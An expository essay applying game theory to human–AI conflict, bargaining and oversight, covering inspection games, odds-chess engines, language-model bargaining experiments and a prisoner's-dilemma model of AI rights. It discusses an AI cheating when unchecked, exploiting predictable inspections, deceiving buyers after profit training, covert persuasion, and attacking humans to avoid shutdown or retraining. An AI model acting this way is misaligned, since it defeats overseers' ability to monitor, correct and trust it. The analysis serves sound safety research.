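# Modelling conflict and bargaining between humans and AI when one side reasons far better than the other

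## Games, equilibrium and the ideal player

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with a 1944 book, and economists, biologists and military planners have used it since. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI now use it to ask how humans and AI systems might fight, bargain or monitor each other. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Game Theory* lists superhuman strategic planning among the features that could help AI agents extort what they want.

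Most game theory assumes that players reason perfectly and know that everyone else does too. People don't reason perfectly, but with two firms or two governments one can at least hope that both sides make errors of similar size. That would no longer be true if one side were an AI that reasoned far better than the people it dealt with, and it isn't obvious which standard results would still hold.

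### A game in one table

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players weight each payoff by its probability and compare the averages, called expected payoffs.

In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) give a simple example that illustrates most of the definitions. A consumer buys a software licence and agrees to restrictions she would profit from breaking. The vendor can inspect, which costs money, and can demand a large penalty if she has broken them. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The vendor's payoff comes first in each cell.

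| | Consumer complies | Consumer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Vendor inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the consumer cheats, the vendor's best response is to inspect, since −6 beats −10. If she complies, the vendor's best response is not to inspect, since 0 beats −1.

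A *dominant strategy* is an action that is best for a player whatever the other does. Neither player has one here. If each inspection reduced the vendor's payoff by 5 more units, not inspecting would become the vendor's dominant strategy. It would give the vendor 0 rather than −6 if the consumer complies, and −10 rather than −11 if she cheats.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. No single cell of the table qualifies, because in every cell one player would rather have done something else. The players therefore have to randomise. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. If the vendor inspects with probability p, cheating gives the consumer an average payoff of 10(1 − p) − 90p. At p = 0.1 this equals the 0 she gets from complying, so she is indifferent between the two.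 Similarly, the vendor is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the consumer cheats with probability 0.2. In this equilibrium the vendor's expected payoff is −2 and the consumer's is 0.

Oddly, each player's probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, the consumer still cheats one time in five, but the vendor's inspection rate falls to 5%. An analyst who predicts this assumes that both players will work out these probabilities, or at least learn to play them.

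In a *zero-sum game* the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. The inspection game is not zero-sum, because when the vendor catches the consumer cheating the payoffs add up to −96, and both would have preferred that the consumer had been honest and the vendor had not inspected.

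The *security level* is the most a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, call it the maxmin value, because the player finds the worst result of each strategy and takes the best of those. The vendor's worst result is −6 from inspecting and −10 from not inspecting, so its security level is −6, and randomising doesn't improve it. The equilibrium payoff of −2 is four units better but, unlike the security level, depends on a belief about what the consumer will do.

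In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent equals the equilibrium payoff, as von Neumann proved in 1928. In matching pennies, for example, a player who tosses the coin fairly gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average, which is also the equilibrium payoff. This holds however clever the opponent is, provided that the opponent can't foresee the toss. In other games, the gap between the guaranteed payoff and the equilibrium payoff can be large or small. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey by Halpern (2008), reports Tennenholtz's result that in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the bid, the equilibrium payoff is at most e (about 2.7) times what a bidder can guarantee without any assumption about the rivals.

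*Commitment* means binding oneself in advance to a course of action in a way the other side can see and believe. Suppose the vendor commits to inspecting 11% of the time. The consumer's expected payoff from cheating is then 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1, so she complies. The vendor's expected payoff rises from −2 to −0.11, because the inspections are now its only cost.

The gain from this one announcement is large, but it depends heavily on the consumer's competence, because the optimal commitment against a perfect reasoner only just deters cheating. If she mistakenly thinks the rate is 9%, she calculates that cheating pays +1 and cheats, and the vendor's expected payoff falls to −9.56. A vendor who doubts her arithmetic could inspect 20% of the time instead. Cheating would then be worth −10 to her, so a small misjudgment would not tempt her to cheat, and the vendor's expected payoff would be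 only slightly negative, at −0.2, if she complied.

### What the ideal player does

These calculations assume an *ideal player*, one that sees every consequence of what it knows and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This description combines several assumptions, which are worth separating because a real player can satisfy one but not another.

Logical omniscience is the most demanding of these assumptions. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, most formal models of decision making include this assumption, and theorists have found it hard to remove. An ideal chess player who knows the rules, for example, also knows whether White can force a win, since the answer follows from the rules. An ideal poker player still doesn't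 know the other player's cards, because they don't follow from what the player knows. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Game-theoretic models can limit what players know while still assuming that they reason perfectly. Game theorists have modelled players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs, beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that in the standard versions of all these models, the players still believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, and this is common knowledge among them.

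The ideal player also finds best responses instantly and without effort, however many strategies there are to choose from. This assumption is harmless in the licence game, where anyone can do the sums on paper, but it quickly becomes unrealistic as games get longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If they play it n times in a row, a strategy is a complete plan for reacting to every possible history. Halpern gives the number of such plans as 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1), which is about 2.1 billion for five rounds and roughly 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

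Shortcuts exist for many games, so a raw count overstates the difficulty. But in 2006 two teams of computer scientists proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in general is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. When Halpern wrote, researchers believed, but had not proved, that no method could solve those problems in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the game.

Finally, game theorists usually assume *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the version of the licence game with more expensive inspections, the consumer knows that the vendor is rational and infers that the vendor won't inspect. She therefore cheats, and the vendor gets −10. This inference needs only one layer of knowledge, but longer chains of inference need more, and common knowledge supplies them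 all.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to play a Nash equilibrium. It implies only that players will avoid any strategy that does worse than some alternative, whatever the other players do, then any strategy that becomes inferior in this way once those are removed, and so on until no more can be removed. In many games, this rules out very few strategies.

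Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one, and 0 if they miss each other. Ann goes to the bad café because she is certain Bob will, and Bob goes to the good one because he is certain Ann will. They get nothing, even though each has chosen a best response to their own belief and can consistently believe the other is rational. Two players are in equilibrium if both are rational and each is right about what the other will do. Critics of the concept, with Tan and Werlang (1988) among the earliest, have asked how players who choose simultaneously could come to be right about each other. Shared history or convention may make their beliefs accurate, but reasoning power alone may not, especially against an opponent who behaves erratically.

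### Simon's bounded rationality

No physical agent meets this standard, because inference takes time, memory and energy, and brains and data centres have limited amounts of each. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, from the middle of a chess game. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need about 30 million years. Faster hardware raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Kelly and Schulte on the rule that one should disbelieve any claim that contradicts the evidence. An agent that isn't omniscient can't always follow this rule, even with unlimited computing resources.

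Simon wanted to replace the all-knowing decision-maker of economic theory with one whose choices fit the information and computing capacity it actually has. In 1957 he named this *bounded rationality*. The term now covers any choice limited by a player's time, memory, attention or computing power.

Simon's main suggestion was that real agents stop searching once they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. A seller who had all the offers at once would take the highest, but offers tend to come one at a time. In chess, Simon tried searching only for lines that led to clearly won positions, and dropping a move when he found a good reply to it. In two test positions, this cut the 10²⁴ continuations to fewer than 100. He also distinguished the actions available to an agent from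 the smaller set that the agent considers. A bounded player can lose because it never considered a move, which is a different failure from misjudging it.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that unrealistic assumptions don't matter so long as the predictions are good enough for the purpose, as when a physicist ignores air resistance. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) agreed that ignoring air resistance is sensible when it makes little difference, but replied that the assumption is then not wildly unrealistic. He allowed that assuming perfect rationality might work for stable economies near competitive equilibrium, but thought the case for replacing that assumption became strong where uncertainty and attempts to outguess an opponent play a central part. He believed game theory had greatly clarified such situations but did not describe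 how people behave in them, and in most cases gave no advice that anyone could use given the limited computing power of "men and computers".

Simon seems right about this, including about computers. An AI is a program on finite hardware, so its reasoning is bounded too, however capable it becomes. The ideal player is a limit that some agents come closer to than others. Later theorists have modelled more precisely how agents fall short of it, for example with players who make random mistakes (quantal response) or who think only a fixed number of steps ahead (level-k reasoning).

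### Three situations with an AI on one side

The assumption is especially questionable in three situations between humans and AI. In one, an AI decides whether to seize power by comparing what it expects from an attempt, including the chance of failure, with what it expects from remaining under human control. Before it decides, the humans choose their defences and perhaps what to offer the AI if it makes no attempt.

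In another case, humans offer a deal to a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They might promise it something it wants in return for honest work or for disclosing its goals. Each side has to judge whether the other will keep its word and compare the offer with its *disagreement point*, what it gets if bargaining fails.

The last is oversight, where humans check an AI's work, approve or refuse its actions, and may shut it down. This resembles the licence game, with the AI as the consumer. Checking takes resources, so the overseers can't check everything, and the AI may do better by cheating whenever nobody is checking.

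Suppose the two sides of the licence game differ in ability. The vendor means to inspect one licence in ten at random but, like most people, is bad at being random, and the consumer spots the pattern. She complies when an inspection is coming and cheats the other nine times. Her average payoff rises from 0 to 9, and the vendor's falls from −2 to −9.1, well below the −6 that inspecting every licence would have guaranteed. Both averages change even though the payoff table and the inspection rate are the same as before. Which of the standard conclusions still hold if only one side is close to the ideal?

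## What it means for one side to reason better than the other

The consumer raised her average payoff from 0 to 9 by spotting the pattern in the vendor's inspections. To do this she had to be better at finding patterns than the vendor was at hiding them, but she didn't have to be an ideal player.

Suppose she has a weakness too: she decides when to cheat using a simple formula that produces random-looking numbers. Anyone with a large computer could work out the formula from a few hundred of her past choices. The vendor would gain a good deal from finding the pattern, but has only a clerk with a spreadsheet, who can't find it. In practice, the vendor can predict her choices no better than if she rolled dice.

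*Asymmetric boundedness* describes a contest like this one, in which both players have limited reasoning, but one is so much less limited that it is close to ideal from the other's standpoint. To make that exact, one can ask what the stronger player's errors are worth to the weaker one. Consider only the strategies that the weaker player can find and carry out with the time and tools it has. Let c₀ be the strategy it would choose if it took its opponent for an ideal player. Let c₁ be the one it would choose after learning everything it can about S, the way the opponent really plays. If u is the weaker player's expected payoff, the opponent's errors are worth

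u(c₁, S) − u(c₀, S).

When this difference is close to zero, the weaker player gains almost nothing from knowing that its opponent is imperfect. In an asymmetric contest, the stronger player can gain a lot from knowing how the weaker player is imperfect, such as the 9 units the consumer gained from the vendor's pattern.

So the stronger player can make frequent and even serious errors, as long as the weaker one can't find them in time or profit from them. The asymmetry also depends on the game and the tools available to each side. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses well can hold any opponent to a draw, however clever. If the vendor rents the large computer, the consumer's advantage may shrink or even reverse.

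### Yudkowsky's efficient agents

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a related notion. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, defines an agent as *efficient* relative to a person in some domain if that person can't reliably predict any of its errors.

An agent is epistemically efficient if others can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. The superintelligence could follow any reasoning that revealed the error and correct its estimate. The idea is modelled on the stock market, where the prices of large companies are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

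An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy satisfies the agent's own preferences at least as well as the best strategy the person can think of. So if someone predicts that such an AI will pursue its goal by some plan, and a listener can think of a better one in five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong.

Asymmetric boundedness requires less than this. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had long known that keeping the executive was a mistake. The mistake persisted because they had no way to make money by correcting it. Such a company isn't efficient relative to its investors, even though they couldn't benefit from its mistake.

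One commenter on the Arbital entry objects that most arguments about AI require far less than efficiency, since a system can be dangerous before it is better than people in every respect. A reply concedes that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion requires much less. This seems right, because an AI could judge many things poorly and still be unbeatable in the contest that matters.

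Another commenter offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the superintelligence could too, because it is better than people at predicting such errors, and it would then correct the estimates. That inference is weak because an agent can be better than people at predicting its own errors overall and still miss a few that they catch. People may also catch an error because they have seen evidence that the agent hasn't.

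### A chess engine without its queen

Chess is good for testing these ideas because ratings measure skill and players can create a handicap by removing pieces. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as efficient relative to them. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* limits this to people "without machine assistance". The exception for people with assistance is large, because anyone with a phone can consult another chess program.

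In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 after removing its queen. Stockfish was rated about 3549 and titotal about 1100. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives a player that far behind roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. titotal avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible, because even exchanges increase the relative advantage of the side with more material. By the usual point values, the human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% advantage. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to get one win.

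titotal concludes that resources can outweigh reasoning, and that humans who discovered a rogue AI early might have the equivalent of an extra queen. But the games can't show how large an advantage that would take outside chess. A reader also replied that discovering the AI early is itself a contest of wits, because a capable AI would avoid revealing itself while it was weak.

Stockfish probably did not play as well as anyone could without a queen. It searches for the move that does best against the best reply, but a side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays. This method does little to favour moves that a person is likely to answer wrongly. An amateur could suggest a better policy, which is to keep the pieces on the board and make the position complicated. By Yudkowsky's test, that would make Stockfish inefficient relative to players some 2,400 rating points below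 it.

Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have built engines that follow this policy. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes training an engine that starts without a knight by playing it against an opponent that imitates strong human play. The team later extended the method to other handicaps. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the team used between 100,000 and 500,000 training games for each network. By December 2025, the version that starts without a queen had played 698,000 games on the website Lichess.

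Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the resulting style. Leela will retreat a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and it chooses odd pawn formations that few people have practised against. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish these moves, but most people can't, so the difference u(c₁, S) − u(c₀, S) is small for them even though the moves are objectively bad. Whether the moves are errors depends on the standard. Against a hurried human, the knight retreat may well have the highest expected payoff, in which case an ideal player would choose it too.

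The results differ greatly. Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of games from March and April 2025, in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. The human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even against Leela playing White without its queen, whereas titotal's rating was 1200.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a series against a version of Leela Chess Zero that gives up its queen in return for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. They played more than 400 games with the extra second. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing score on his first day.

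These figures probably overstate what the engine can do. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a set of graphs of its handicap games, suggests that people who start to win move on to something harder, while people who keep losing stay. Leela also replies almost at once, which tempts people to play too fast. Time limits matter a great deal too. Kaufman, who is 78, usually loses to the queen-odds engine at blitz but beats it when he has more time.

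*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) separates the part of the chess engine Leela's success that comes from calculation from the part that comes from a realistic picture of the opponent. Leela chooses moves by building a tree of possible continuations, and it mostly explores the moves that have turned out well so far for the side making them. A long search therefore finds the opponent's best answer to every trap, and the engine stops setting traps that a person would have fallen into. Joshi's version records how often the search has tried each of the opponent's replies and freezes those proportions after a set number of tries.

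Suppose the only good answer to a trap gets 20% of the early tries. An ordinary search eventually gives it nearly all of them and rates the trap as worthless. Joshi's search goes on assuming that the opponent finds the answer one time in five. The engine's own moves still get the full search. Joshi tested both versions without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, fallible opponent assumed |
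|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, examining 25 times as many positions lowered the win rate by ten points, because the extra calculation went into predicting a stronger opponent than the real one. Computing more is therefore not the same as reasoning better, and a very capable player can do badly by assuming that a weaker opponent is equally capable.

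A player who exploits an opponent's weaknesses can be exploited in return, as Lichess illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks among the three options at random, with equal probability, can't lose on average, but also can't take advantage of an opponent who favours rock. Playing paper every time does take advantage of that opponent, until they notice and switch to scissors. Leela learned in training how people generally play, and it doesn't adjust to the person it is playing. Xiong said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds engines had helped him.

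### Advantages that are not better reasoning

A player can win for reasons unrelated to how well it thinks. titotal's extra queen, for example, was an advantage in power. Private information, patience, speed and the ability to commit can also decide a contest, and the side that reasons worse can have any of them.

Private information is knowledge that one side has and the other lacks, like the cards in a poker hand, and even an ideal player may be unable to deduce it. If humans erase an AI's memory after every run and decide which documents it sees, the AI may be unable to tell a staged opportunity to misbehave from a real one, even if it reasons far better than they do. The humans know which is which, and better reasoning would help the AI only if the staged version contained some clue.

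Patience matters in bargaining because some people lose more from delay than others. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used a game in which this effect is easy to calculate. Two players take turns proposing how to divide 100 points until one accepts the other's proposal. The first player makes the first and third proposals, and if the second player refuses the third, both get nothing. Each refusal multiplies what the first player eventually receives by 0.6 and what the second receives by 0.4.

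Ideal players who care only about points work backwards from the end. In the final stage the second player would accept almost anything, so the first could keep about 100 points, which are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two delays. One stage earlier, the second player must therefore offer the first player 60, which is also worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 after one delay. That leaves 40 for the second player, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. The first player can therefore open by offering 16 and keep 84. If the two players swap their rates of loss, the same steps give an opening offer of 36, and the first player keeps 64. The first player gets 20 points less in the second version, although both players reason perfectly in both.

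Speed helps a player that has to act before a deadline, as Leela's blitz results show, but it is different from the quality of each decision. A perfect chess player who needed an hour per move would lose every blitz game by running out of time.

The ability to commit is even more clearly separate from the ability to reason. The vendor gained from announcing its inspection rate in advance, although nobody was reasoning any better. A time lock on a bank's safe can't reason, but it makes it pointless to threaten the clerk, because the clerk can't open the safe. An AI that reasons very well might still be unable to commit itself. If people can't inspect whatever is supposed to bind it to a promise, they have little reason to rely on the promise, however sincere.

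Real contests mix these advantages. An AI that humans run on thousands of machines at once may have both speed and good reasoning, while the humans hold the power and choose the evidence. The remedy depends on which advantage decides the outcome. More time helps Kaufman against Leela, but it would not help the second player in the bargaining game, who loses by waiting.

### How language models bargain

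Chess engines show that asymmetric boundedness exists in one narrow domain. The AI systems people would bargain with are mostly large language models, which are much more general but not close to ideal in the published experiments.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models and Bayesian agents in a trading game. The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents. Each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar, and kept the gains from trading. Groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game, then played the same games. The Bayesian agents keep a probability for every possible set of values the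 other players might have, rule out those that conflict with what the others accept or refuse, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian agents gained the most. In the simplest version they achieved 74% of the largest possible total gain, although the other players often refused their offers. GPT-4o did about as well as the people, and Gemini did worse. People tended to propose trading one chip for one. The language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, sometimes giving five chips for one. Many of their proposals would have lost them money.

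A simple program that calculates expected gains correctly did better than both people and general-purpose models, but each kind of player traded only with its own kind. The Bayesian agents assume that others will accept any trade that benefits them, which was true of the other Bayesian agents. A person might refuse a lopsided offer out of pride, and the experiment doesn't show how much the agents would lose in that case.

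In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether models could use private information when bargaining over groceries such as rice, salt and tinned tuna. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself, in 80 negotiations for each arrangement of information.

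If both sides knew both limits, they split the gains fairly evenly. If only one side knew both, that side did worse. The table gives the seller's share of the gains minus the buyer's, so that zero is an equal split:

| Model | Only the seller knew both limits | Only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.41 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.33 | +0.25 |
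| GPT-5.5 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.17 | +0.30 |

A side can evidently have private information without being able to exploit it. In all ten cases the better-informed side got the smaller share, even though it tried to mislead the other side. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated the informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. The researchers think the informed side did worse because the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side drifted towards it.

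It is less clear how far this departs from game theory. The prediction that the informed side should win comes from models in which it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or use delay as a signal. Here both sides named prices simultaneously. When the limits are known, any price between them can be an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its own price alone. Still, a near-ideal player that knew exactly how far its opponent could go should have done better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw similar behaviour in preliminary runs with alternating offers.

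They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit when bargaining against a copy without this training. Its reward was its share of the gains, or zero if there was no deal. A trained buyer that knew both limits pushed the price down by 45% of the available gain. A trained seller that knew both limits pushed it up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller.

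With one of the two methods, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer lost money on deals it could have refused, which left it below its security level of zero. Of the three experiments, only this one really sets a better bargainer against a worse one, and the result is the kind of exploitation we would expect from asymmetric boundedness. The buyer's losses came from the offers, while the messages stayed polite and bland throughout.

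Training also went wrong when both sides received it. A single model that learned by playing both roles, with profit as its reward, became a tougher bargainer but not a near-ideal one. It favoured sellers instead of settling on an even split, closed fewer deals, and in some conditions reduced the total gains by up to 14% of what was available.

### People against GPT-5.4

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues had 78 participants, mostly students, play ten rounds of the 100-point game in a laboratory in Osaka. A third of them bargained with each other and the rest with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4.

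The equilibrium opening offer is 16. GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 openings. People offered other people 41.7 on average and the AI 38.2, and almost nobody offered 16.

The AI's answers to people's offers were no closer to ideal play. In a separate run, the researchers asked it to respond 100 times to every possible offer. It accepted 24 points only 30% of the time, 30 points 62% of the time, and 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed the equilibrium counteroffer, which gave the human 60 points and kept 40. But after the delay those 40 points were worth only 16 to it, so it was turning down 24 or 30 points for a counteroffer that would earn it 16 if the human accepted.

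An analyst who trusted the equilibrium would have advised people to open by offering 16. GPT-5.4 would nearly always have refused, and accepting its counteroffer of 60 would have given the human 36 points after the delay. Opening with 38 would have given the human about 61 points on average. People did offer almost exactly 38 on average, although few can have calculated it. They may have offered what they thought another person would accept, and the AI responded much as a person would.

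People also refused offers when doing so lowered their own earnings. Someone who turns down 40 points can't come out ahead, because even all 100 would be worth only 40 after the delay. But when the AI bargained for itself, people refused about 14% of its offers below 50. Whether this was an error depends on what they wanted. In a version of the experiment where the AI's earnings could determine what another participant received, people refused only about 2% of such offers. The refusals therefore look more like decisions about whom to punish than miscalculations.

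GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have overestimated how rational people are here. If it had expected people to accept anything better than what they would get by refusing, it could have offered just 17. When the researchers asked for its reasons, it typically said that offering 40 would make acceptance attractive while leaving it a strong share. In one explanation, it wrongly said that a responder who refused could get at most 16 points, in the last stage. It overlooked that the responder makes an offer in the stage before and could get up to 40. The equilibrium figure is 16, but GPT-5.4 reached it through faulty reasoning. The participants had expected the AI to open more generously than it did.

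The AI also had a handicap unrelated to its reasoning. It had a memory of earlier stages in the same round but not of earlier rounds. The participants could draw on earlier rounds, and over the ten rounds they lowered their opening offers and became more willing to accept unequal ones.

Fu and colleagues mention two other tests from 2026. Affonso compared 25 models across a large set of standard games and found that strategic behaviour differed widely between model families. Chen and Huang had people play retailers who bargained with AI suppliers over prices and quantities. Most results resembled those between two humans, but the AI suppliers obtained higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers. The rules of a negotiation can therefore affect how much one side gains from its skill, even when that side is not close to ideal.

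### Persuasion

Bargainers also try to change each other's minds, and the evidence for an AI advantage is stronger here. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The benefit of reasoning better depends heavily on how the AI uses that ability. In November 2026 Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot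 argued openly.

Persuasiveness is only indirect evidence of better reasoning. A system can persuade because it has more facts available, which is an advantage in information, or because its arguments are good, in which case the listener may be better off for changing their mind. Neither experiment settles the question that matters for asymmetric boundedness, which is whether people can tell when an argument serves the AI's interests rather than their own and discount it accordingly.

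### What newer models may have changed

By December 2026, better models were available than any used in the three bargaining experiments. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, are the most likely to be out of date. A current model would probably not propose trades that lose it money. A newer model, or GPT-5.4 itself with more time to reason, might well also avoid GPT-5.4's mistake about the order of the stages. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the default settings and didn't ask for extra reasoning.

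The evidence is less clear on whether newer models would make better use of private information. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the informed seller's disadvantage shrank from 0.33 to 0.19, but the informed buyer's grew from 0.25 to 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 as an informed buyer and no better as an informed seller. The Claude models ran without extended reasoning to save money, so their results may understate what they could do.

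The effect of training for profit seems more likely to last, because it comes from the reward rather than from a gap in the model's abilities. The evidence so far comes from one small model that bargained over groceries with its reasoning switched off. A stronger model would have more ways to mislead a buyer, but it might also have less need to do so to make a profit.

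## Models of human–AI conflict that assume two rational sides

Most formal work on conflict between humans and AI assumes that both sides choose well, although the equilibrium predicted GPT-5.4's bargaining poorly. The assumption can be harmless, because some conclusions need very little rationality. Others need each side to predict the other correctly, and a few need common knowledge. These requirements differ a good deal between models, and sometimes between steps of the same argument.

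### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what would happen if misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) appeared under today's law. By AGI they mean highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under that law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the company finds that the system is pursuing goals the company doesn't share, it has good reason to retrain or replace the system, and the police and courts would side with the company. The AI has good reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is shut down.

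Salib and Goldstein call this situation the state of nature and let each side either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
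| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with much higher stakes than the original. Attacking is a dominant strategy for both sides. A side that attacks gets 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side ignores it. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

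Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, that attacks cause losses, that attacking is better than only defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

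This conclusion requires very little rationality. Each side only has to know its own payoffs and pick the larger one, without predicting anything. A government with no idea how the AI reasoned would still do best to attack.

The payoff of 1,000 for mutual attack already takes into account the chances of winning and losing, so giving both sides the same figure means assuming that they fight equally well. Suppose instead that the AI plans so much better that fighting back only adds to the destruction and leaves humans with −500. Attacking is then no longer dominant for humans, because they would do better to accept 0 than to fight an attacking AI. The AI would still attack, and humans who foresaw this would not resist. A difference in reasoning ability can therefore change the outcome even in a game where neither side originally had to predict what the other would do.

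Salib and Goldstein believe their game-theoretic model of competition between humans and AGI is the first formal one, but an economist analysed a family of simpler two-by-two games in 2018. In these games, a human decides whether to run a strong AI or shut it down, and the AI decides whether to be benign or hostile, based only on how each player ranks the four outcomes. A very risk-averse human shuts the AI down. Under other rankings there may be several equilibria, or a single one that both players would gladly give up if something could guarantee that the AI would be benign. The AI's rankings were guesswork, since nobody can know a superintelligence's preferences in advance, but both players were still assumed to choose best responses.

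### Contracts instead of attacks

Salib and Goldstein first consider changing the law to give AI systems basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans can then either ignore the AI or exploit it by making it work mostly for them, and the AI can either attack or obey. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The payoffs in the other three cells do not change.

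Exploiting the AI is the dominant strategy for humans, since it gives them 1,000 rather than 0 if the AI attacks and 3,500 rather than 3,000 if it obeys. The AI has no dominant strategy. It does better to obey humans who exploit it (1,500 against 1,000) and to attack humans who ignore it (5,000 against 3,000), so its choice depends on what it expects humans to do. It obeys because it expects to be exploited. If it expected to be ignored, it would attack, so humans would become less safe in this game if they became more altruistic, as Salib and Goldstein point out.

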